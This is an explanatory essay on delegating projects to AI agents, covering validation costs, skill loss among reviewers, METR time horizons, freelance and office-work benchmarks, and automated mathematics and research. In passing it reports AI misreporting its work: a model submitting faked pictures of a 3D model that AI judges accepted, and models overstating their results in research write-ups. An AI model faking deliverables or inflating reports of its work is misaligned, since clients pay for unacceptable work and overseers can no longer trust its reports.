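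The scientists spent some of the time AI saved them checking its work. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) gives an average saving of just under seven hours a week among those who reported a net saving. Hall reports that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes, which is a real loss but leaves most of the time saved.

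These are scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI, though that gives them little reason to exaggerate the backlog.

A growing backlog can be a good sign. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and it used to have 12 to choose from but now has 100. Its backlog has grown from 2 to 90, but if it can pick out the best ten, it will probably discover more than before. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

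The laboratory then has to choose the right ideas to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends weighing how plausible an idea is, what it costs to test, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. A dull simulation may be worth running first if it would settle whether to do twenty later experiments. People might keep this job for a while, but Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help with it too. About half of the scientists in the survey said AI had encouraged safer projects in their own work, so AI may already be influencing their choices, sometimes for the worse.

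The survey also doesn't show that people are holding research up. If cells take three weeks to grow, hiring another biologist won't make them grow faster. In Amdahl's law, those three weeks count towards the part that AI has not sped up, but they are not human work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Codreanu told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can test their ideas entirely on a computer, although they still need computing power and good data. Most software projects are like this, so a backlog in biology is weak evidence about what limits software projects.

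*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This suggests that they concentrate on the places where their knowledge is most useful. But the messages don't show whether the other answers were fine, or whether the scientists checked them elsewhere or not at all. Two of the researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the third is a paid contractor there.

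### Someone has to answer for the work

Another argument for keeping people involved is that they can be held liable, which would matter even if agents never needed help. If a tool hides a theft, shareholders can sue or dismiss the director who signed the accounts, but an agent has no money or career to lose. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect people and companies willing to accept liability for AI's work to earn more as agents do more of it.

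This is a good argument that somebody must be responsible, but that person doesn't need to be skilled at the work. An insurer can cover houses against fire without employing anyone who could build them. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell similar insurance for AI's output. Such a company mainly needs enough money to pay claims and a good estimate of how often things go wrong.

Responsibility also doesn't show that a person makes the work better. Suppose one reconciliation tool in every 1,000 contains a mistake that costs £20,000. The average loss is £20 per tool, so an insurer could charge £25 and make a profit. Paying the accountant £200 to check each tool would cost ten times as much as catching every mistake would save, so it makes sense to leave most tools unchecked. If one tool in 20 had such a mistake, the average loss would be £1,000, and her check would be worth paying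 for even if she caught only half of the mistakes. The insurer is equally responsible in both cases, but whether to involve the accountant depends on how often the agent is wrong and how good she is at noticing.

The law can tie responsibility to skill by allowing only qualified people to sign off on work, as many countries do for company audits. This maintains demand for qualified people, but an auditor who passed the exams twenty years ago may have lost the skills since. Such a rule also limits how quickly a project can finish, however good the agents become. If the law requires a review that takes three days, the project takes at least three days, even if the reviewer finds no mistakes.

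## Two views on whether losing skill matters

If people stay in a project mainly to check an agent's work, they need to be able to tell good work from bad. Some people argue that delegation weakens that skill. Others reply that tools have taken over skilled work many times before, and that people moved on to harder problems and were better off. Both sides have good historical evidence, but it comes from machines that differ from agents in important ways.

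### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known argument that automation weakens the people who supervise it comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The paper covers operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers who design automatic systems may see the operator as unreliable and try to do without one. But they can only automate what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

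Taking over from an automatic system requires practice. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. This kind of skill fades without use (researchers have since measured fading skills in doctors and pilots), so an expert who has spent years watching the automatic system may now control the plant like a beginner. The expert will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

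People also remember best the knowledge they use often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

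Even highly motivated people cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch for them, but somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy a number without noticing what it is. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

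Bainbridge argued that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is out of control.

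### From control rooms to code review

Suppose the accountant's firm has its programmer do code review, reading each change an agent proposes before it goes into the program. He hasn't traced a bug himself for a year, and he doesn't know why the agent arranged the program as it did. The last thirty changes were fine, so he expects the next one to be fine. If it contains a serious mistake, he is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator.

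In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) set out how reviewers might lose skill. They collected blog posts and online discussions by programmers, used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and then worked out by hand how the claims fit together. In the resulting theory, polished code makes reviewers less careful, and code that no person planned is harder to check because nobody can explain what it was meant to do. Reviewers who write less code and skim what they review also get less practice, so their next review is worse, and this could become a vicious circle.

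*The Vibe Paradox* (2026), which used recordings of brain activity, suggests that supervising an agent puts a higher mental load on developers than using AI that does not act by itself. Developers also became less invested in the result when they used an agent. Those who used the agent on the code they knew least reported more trust in AI. Bainbridge had described monitoring without skill as "very boring but very responsible".

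Agarwal and colleagues' theory summarises what programmers believe, and the researchers haven't tested it. Some of their own data point the other way. In their sample of public software projects, the share of agents' accepted changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for changes written by people. This suggests that people can respond to a new tool by checking it more, though it doesn't show that anyone reviewed the changes carefully. The researchers think the outcome depends largely on how teams organise reviews.

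*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that Bainbridge's evidence is industrial and predates modern AI, so applying it to code review is only an analogy and doesn't show how large the effect would be. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a programmer can spend an afternoon on a change, run it, and ask another agent to explain it. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Her points about fine control and emergencies therefore apply poorly to code review. Her points about knowledge apply better, because a reviewer also has to remember how programs fail, and mostly learned this by writing programs that failed.

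### Skills that moved up a level

The history of the compiler is the best precedent for the opposite view. A compiler translates human-readable code into the instructions a computer runs. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that before 1954 almost all programmers wrote those instructions themselves, or something very close to them. They saw this as creative work that nobody could automate, with some reason, because earlier automatic systems made computers run five to ten times slower. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus (1976) compares these programmers to a priesthood and says they treated plans to open programming to others with "hostility and derision".

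John Backus led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN compiler. The team thought it might fail if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. But the compiled programs were often as fast or faster, and some of the ways the compiler rearranged code astonished the team. IBM distributed it in April 1957, and by the autumn of 1958 it was producing more than half of the instructions for the computer model it was made for, of which there were about 66.

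Writing programs in machine instructions was hard to learn, and most later programmers never needed the skill. Programming and debugging had made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer, so the savings were large. Scientists and engineers could write their own programs, and programmers could attempt larger ones. Few programmers today could write a useful program in machine instructions, and lacking that skill rarely harms them.

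Pocket calculators caused a similar argument in schools. The Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* reported that some parents and teachers feared children would never really learn to add and subtract, while supporters said calculators let children think about how to solve the problem. Research has mostly favoured the supporters, and it shows that using a machine for a task does not always make people worse at it. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 studies and found that calculators, used alongside ordinary teaching, improved the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills. A later review of maths teaching for the EEF, an English education charity, reached a similar conclusion and rated the evidence as strong.

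But the pupils in these studies were usually still learning arithmetic. Hembree found one exception, in Grade 4 (ages nine and ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to damage basic skills. The EEF review advises against daily use in primary school and finds calculators most effective when teachers combine them with mental arithmetic. *The Calculator Question* (Cavanagh, 2008) reports a Vanderbilt University study in which calculators helped or made no difference, depending on whether children already knew basic multiplication facts. These studies are good evidence for using calculators to complement arithmetic, but they don't show that children could have skipped learning it, which would be the closer parallel to delegating a whole project.

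Some people think programmers can now give up the skill of reviewing code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can do everything reviewers do, at lower cost, and that people mostly approve agents' code because it looks right and passes its tests. It cites earlier work at Microsoft that concluded that code reviews don't find deep mistakes in logic even when people wrote the code. If so, there is less reviewing skill to lose than Bainbridge's argument assumes. Monperrus ran no new experiment, and he acknowledges that an agent may approve a change when a person would have admitted to being unsure.

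He would keep people for high-risk changes and for cases where the reviewing agent is uncertain. This raises Bainbridge's problem again, because those people would face only rare and difficult cases, without the routine reviews that might have prepared them.

### Whether agents are like compilers

Programmers could safely forget machine instructions because compilers rarely make mistakes and are always available. When a compiled program does go wrong, the error usually shows in its behaviour, so nobody has to inspect the instructions. Agents make mistakes more often, are not always available, and make errors that are harder to notice without inspecting their work.

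Agents are less reliable than compilers. The FORTRAN compiler had many faults too, and Backus's team spent months fixing the ones customers found, so agents may also improve with use. But compiling is an easier task, because a program already specifies exactly what to calculate. A request in English leaves many choices open, and an agent may make them differently each time. A compiler that failed even one time in a thousand would be close to useless, and in May 2026 Claude still failed far more often than that on Anthropic's hardest coding tasks.

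*Djinnlang* (2026) describes an attempt to make language models as dependable as compilers. The programmer writes only a specification, in a formal language. A language model writes the code and the proofs, and a checking program accepts the result only if the specification has a single possible meaning and the code satisfies it. Nobody has to read the code, but the method is still expensive.

Even this wouldn't have prevented the error in the accountant's reconciliation tool. She could specify unambiguously that a payment must leave the bank in the month the firm records it, and the tool would then provably do the wrong thing. Writing such an exact rule might have made her think of month-end payments, but only because she knows about reconciliation. With a perfectly reliable agent, the programmer could safely forget how to program, but the accountant would still need to know how accounts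 work.

Availability is less of a problem. Most people reach an agent through another company's servers, so an outage can cut them off from it in a way that doesn't happen with a compiler on their own computer. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, describes a developer who noticed during a ChatGPT outage that he had stopped reading documentation and was pasting error messages into the chatbot instead. For most work, an outage only means waiting a few hours. A firm that can't wait could pay for agents from two companies, which would probably cost less than keeping a programmer in practice for emergencies.

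The hardest condition to meet is that errors are obvious. Some are, such as a crash or a total that doesn't match the bank balance. But if the tool confuses two customers who each paid £400, every total is still correct, and the firm may find out only when it demands money from somebody who has already paid. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code.

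People are bad at noticing such errors even in arithmetic. In *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019), 240 students solved problems with an on-screen calculator. For half of them, the calculator added 15% to two of the answers. One problem was to find the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Only 21% of the students who used the calculator on that problem corrected the answer or redid the calculation. On the other problem, a harder division, 7% did. Students who were better with numbers were more likely to notice. In a later experiment, paying students for good performance did not make them more suspicious.

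So calculators don't meet this condition either. People can still rely on them because they are almost never wrong. Spotting errors matters much less when errors are very rare, so the case for letting a skill go rests mainly on how reliable the agent is at the task.

### What Anthropic's staff noticed

People who build AI were among the first to face this choice. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it.

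Many said they could do more kinds of work. Engineers who normally worked on databases and servers built interfaces, and researchers made their own visualisations. One produced an interface that surprised the company's designers, and told them that Claude had built it.

Some of the same people felt their deeper skills fading. One said that debugging a hard problem used to mean reading a lot of irrelevant code, which taught them how the whole system worked, but Claude now went straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask AI. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. Some engineers occasionally did tasks by hand to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could do them.

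Others weren't worried. One admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. Another objected that "getting rusty" is only a problem if coding goes back to how it was before AI, which this engineer didn't expect. Several compared the change to the arrival of higher-level programming languages, though one added that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of computer memory as a result.

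These are people's impressions of their own abilities, and Anthropic didn't test anyone's unaided performance. The answers weren't anonymous, and the staff were describing their employer's product, so they may have exaggerated its benefits, though they had less reason to exaggerate their worries. Models have also improved for more than a year since the study. More than half of the staff said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so they were still getting a lot of practice. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what happens to somebody who delegates nearly everything.

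*Stack Underflow* (Malouf, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Malouf, a software engineer with more than ten years' experience, took a coding test partly for fun. He could have taught somebody the solution but couldn't write it, and gave up. He says he still knew how to design large systems. This is only one person's account, but it fits the second view's prediction that people lose lower-level skills, such as writing code, and keep higher-level ones, such as designing systems.

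People still disagree about whether the higher skill can last without the lower one. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Skill Decay*, says most of his judgement came from thousands of small experiences, such as tracking down failures and living with designs that looked good until he used them. If Osmani is right, Malouf's knowledge of design may outlast his coding skill by years because he has already had those experiences, but it may go out of date if he stops having new ones.

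### When lost skill costs more than delegation saves

A calculation with invented numbers can help show when lost skill matters. Suppose delegating a task saves 5 hours, and a serious error that nobody catches takes 200 hours to fix. A reviewer who stays in practice catches 80% of serious errors, and one who has lost the skill catches 40%.

If the agent makes a serious error in 10% of tasks, then 100 tasks contain 10 of them. The practised reviewer misses 2 and the unpractised one misses 6. The 4 extra missed errors lose the firm 800 hours, but delegation saved only 500, so the firm would have been better off not delegating. If the agent makes serious errors in 2% of tasks, the unpractised reviewer misses 0.8 more on average than the practised one. That loses the firm 160 hours, so delegation still saves it 340 hours overall.

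The two sides balance where the saving on each task equals the expected cost of the lost skill:

break-even error rate = 5 / (200 × (0.8 − 0.4)) = 6.25%

Above about 6%, the harm from lost skill outweighs the benefit of delegation. This assumes that people who do the work by hand leave as many errors as an agent with a practised reviewer. If they leave more, this comparison understates the benefit of delegation.

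Changing one assumption at a time can move the answer a long way:

| Assumption | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| As above | 6.25% |
| Automatic tests catch 75% of serious errors before the reviewer sees them | 25% |
| The same tests, but the remaining errors are harder, so reviewers catch 70% or 10% | 17% |
| A practised reviewer catches only 50% | 25% |
| A missed error costs 2,000 hours | 0.6% |

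Automatic tests help a lot, though less if they mostly catch errors anyone would have noticed. Losing reviewers' skill matters little if Monperrus is right that even good reviewers miss most deep mistakes, but it matters a great deal where one missed error could be a disaster, as in a payment system.

More reliable agents reduce the harm from lost skill, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Bainbridge's last irony implies that a reviewer who rarely sees an error gets worse at spotting them. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the unpractised reviewer now catches only 10% of errors instead of 40%. The lost skill then adds 2.8 hours per task, rather than the 1.6 it would have added if the reviewer had got no worse. That is still well below the 8 hours it added before the agent improved, and below the 5 hours that delegation saves.

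The firm could also delegate only some of its tasks. Suppose doing one task in five by hand is enough to keep the reviewer in practice. The firm then gives up an average of 1 hour per task, which is worthwhile if serious errors exceed 1.25% of tasks, compared with 6.25% for doing every task by hand. At an error rate of 3%, delegating everything is better than delegating nothing, but doing a fifth of the work by hand is better than either. The one in five is a guess. If a reviewer had to do four tasks in five by hand to stay in practice, doing so would be worthwhile only above an error rate of 5%.

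## Whether agents can finish whole projects alone

Both the harm from lost skill and the case for keeping people on a project depend on how often agents fail. Agents already finish some projects that would take a person weeks, but fail at others that a competent employee could do in a morning. METR produced the most widely cited measurements of how long a task agents can complete alone.

### How METR measures time horizons

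METR gives people and agents the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 of them, mostly in software. The easiest, such as picking out the right kind of file from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to greatly speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 attempts, and METR used these to work out how long most of the tasks take a person.

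Agents then attempted the tasks, and a program scored their work. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a curve for each model to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

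The test soon became too easy to measure models well. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they weren't much use for assessing a model that could do nearly all of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

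METR therefore added longer tasks and published the results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

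A working month is about 167 hours. If the trend holds, the time until agents can do a month-long task half the time is:

log₂(167 / 27) × 3.6 months ≈ 2.6 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months

That would be early September 2027. Kwa and colleagues, extending the slower trend of 2025, had expected it between late 2028 and early 2031. If the doubling time returned to seven months tomorrow, it would happen in mid-2028.

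The trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the September date by only about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is little more than one doubling.

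It matters more whether the next sixfold increase will be as easy as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 30 and 160 hours, difficulty could again rise slowly, or it could rise steeply.

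METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on work that is hard to score, so these weaknesses may not last.

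METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in September on Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable Anthropic model. The model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but METR thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

### What a 50% success rate hides

The accountant doesn't want a reconciliation tool that has a 50% chance of working. A simple model shows what a 27-hour horizon might mean for somebody who needs better odds. Suppose that in every hour's worth of work, an agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the result. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then:

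success = 0.5^(t / 27)

The agent succeeds at a quarter of 54-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 9 hours or less, and 99% only on tasks of less than half an hour.

METR's measurements suggest that this model is too generous. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate makes them only about three times shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of 5.5. If the factor of five still holds, and success follows the kind of curve that METR fits, a 27-hour horizon works out as follows:

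| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR-style curve, with a factor of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

Only the 27-hour figure is a measurement, and the figures for 99% are especially uncertain because they depend on the far end of a curve.

Some failures probably have nothing to do with a task's length. If an agent cannot do one task in ten, and fails at a constant rate as it works on the others, its 80% horizon is almost exactly a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is the ratio METR found. Such an agent could never reach a 99% success rate, even on one-minute tasks, unless somebody could tell in advance which tasks not to give it.

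A 50% success rate can still be very useful when failure is easy to notice. If the accountant can check in ten minutes whether a tool works, she can have five agents build one each, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will work if their failures are independent. The extra attempts don't help if she can't tell which tools work.

Trying again helps when an agent fails, though failures are rarely independent because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. METR's older set had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only 4 reliably. Someone who could check the results easily and with certainty could have got 14 working results by trying often enough, while someone who had to accept the first attempt could have counted on only 4.

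### Paid projects and office work

METR's tasks come with instructions that a stranger can follow, and most have a program to mark the answer, but paying clients provide neither. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for money, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. People compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The score is the share of projects that pass.

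In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

Some of that gain comes from how people set up the agents. In the July test, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50, because it costs more to run. A firm can use a reviewing agent and a larger budget too, so the results are fair evidence of what agents can do, but these additions make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

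Across different fields, a project's length is a weak predictor of whether an agent can do it, according to 新智元. Longer tasks are harder for AI within programming, but an agent that can write a week's worth of code may still fail to make a short animation. A 27-hour horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do in other fields.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped develop the index, also tried replacing the human judges with AI ones. The AI judges ranked the agents in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of its 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself could tell. A client who relied on an AI judge would have paid for a lot of unacceptable work.

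Epoch AI tried a similar experiment on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In February 2026, one of its researchers had tried to get AI to do his job, and it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best two models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI ability, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The share of work that is ready to use may be lower than 65%, because a report with the right data and clear charts could meet most of the criteria for a good report and still reach a wrong conclusion.

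AI companies have the most experience of delegating research to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to release.

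OpenAI published a follow-up in November with success rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a model once it is trained.

These results are much worse than METR's, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this makes forecasts based on METR's chart badly misleading. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times the horizon seen inside OpenAI, which he puts at about 12 minutes, and 41 times the one seen inside Google.

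Much of this gap may come from differences in whose working time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours, which is close to the length of task that OpenAI's agents finish about half the time. If OpenAI's task lengths describe how long its own researchers would take, this adjustment would reduce Naam's 33 to between about 2 and 7. The correction is rough because the contractor comparison covered only a few tasks.

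Naam's critics also point out that some requests inside a company may be impossible. If more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. But impossible requests take up a company's time too, and an agent that could recognise them would be more useful than one that spent hours on them.

Even if both objections are right, a firm shouldn't treat METR's hours as hours of its own staff's time. Handing over a task within the 27-hour horizon might save the accountant's programmer only an afternoon, because the programmer already knows the firm's systems.

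### Mathematics with very few people

Mathematics is where agents have completed their largest projects with the fewest people. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. The mathematician Andrew Wiles had completed a proof in the 1990s, so the agents had an argument to work from. They had to write it out without gaps in a formal language so that a program could check every step.

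One person directing the work could hardly have read everything that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days, but nobody needed to, because the checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. A person mainly has to check that the agents proved the right theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier to specify than the accountant's tool, since it can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

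In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by staff, finished the work in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so agents can sometimes check experts' work more thoroughly than experts have.

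AI can find new proofs too. In the same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), they found the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean, a widely used proof-checking language, a day later. This is strong evidence that agents can do more than repeat what people have already done. But mathematicians had posed the question and spent decades establishing that it was worth answering.

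A proof checker also leaves some questions open, such as whether a proof properly credits earlier work, because it checks only logic. Later in October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined, and five outside experts accepted it. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

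### Tests of research

Most research has no equivalent of a proof checker, but some has a test that comes close. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which agents worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, such as deceiving or flattering users, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The study covered failures that its researchers already knew how to measure, so the agents could try a method, look at the score and try another. They did not have to work out which failures mattered or how to detect them.

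Agents did much worse in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), in which Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method as effective as one people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

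In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects is a small sample, and the researchers may have been harsh on approaches that differed from their own. Still, the study suggests that the agents did not fail for lack of programming ability.

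Perhaps the agents lacked a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, which researchers often call taste. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (2026) by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Wang repeated the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored below it.

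With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. So the original 60% is weak evidence that any model had taste, and the lower scores in November don't show that models are getting worse. The estimate for people is well outside the range for guessing. But experts' opinions are an imperfect standard, because nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to better research.

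### Why cheap tests matter so much

An agent can make up for poor judgement if it can test a lot of ideas. Suppose one in a hundred of its ideas works. If each test takes a minute and costs a penny, it can test a thousand ideas in a day for £10, and it will almost certainly find one that works. If each test takes a day and costs £500, it can test seven in a week, and its chance of finding one that works is about 7%. A researcher with better judgement, whose ideas work one time in five, would have about a 79% chance with seven tests.

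This fits most of the results. A program can check a step in a proof quickly, and experiments on small AI models are fairly cheap. Epoch AI's test had a clear score too, but each experiment on a new training method used computing time and money, so the agents had to choose their experiments carefully. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, experts made the final judgement after the work was finished, so the agents couldn't use it.

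An agent therefore needs more than a clear score to succeed. It has to be able to get that score many times during the work, at a price somebody will pay. The score also has to measure what people want, and the accountant's three months of old accounts did not cover everything she wanted.

Feedback that is easy to get also helps companies train better models. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. The performance gap between work that is easy to check and other work could therefore persist, or even grow, while models improve at both.

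So far, though, agents are getting better at a lot of work that is hard to check. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's original tasks for messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on the less messy ones. The rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% is stronger evidence, because people judged its real projects, which no program could have graded.

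The evidence that agents are learning to choose research well is much weaker. The newer models in the TASTE test did no better than older ones, even though they were far better at software. The test is small and covers only one field, but it measures the skill agents would need before a company could leave them to run its research.

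## What the person giving the instructions still contributes

If agents are still poor at deciding what is worth doing, the person who decides should affect how well a project turns out. The largest attempt to measure this is Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People who understood the problem succeeded much more often than people who didn't, while a background in programming made little difference. But the study is weak evidence about cause and effect, and it excludes many cases where someone sends one request and leaves.

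### Knowing the problem and knowing how to program

In the transcripts Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what counts as done, and 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. Anthropic got these figures by having one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and credit each one to the person or the agent.

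The shares show who made a decision, but not whether the person had to make it. If the accountant asks for the leftover entries in date order, that counts as her decision even if the agent would have sorted them by date anyway.

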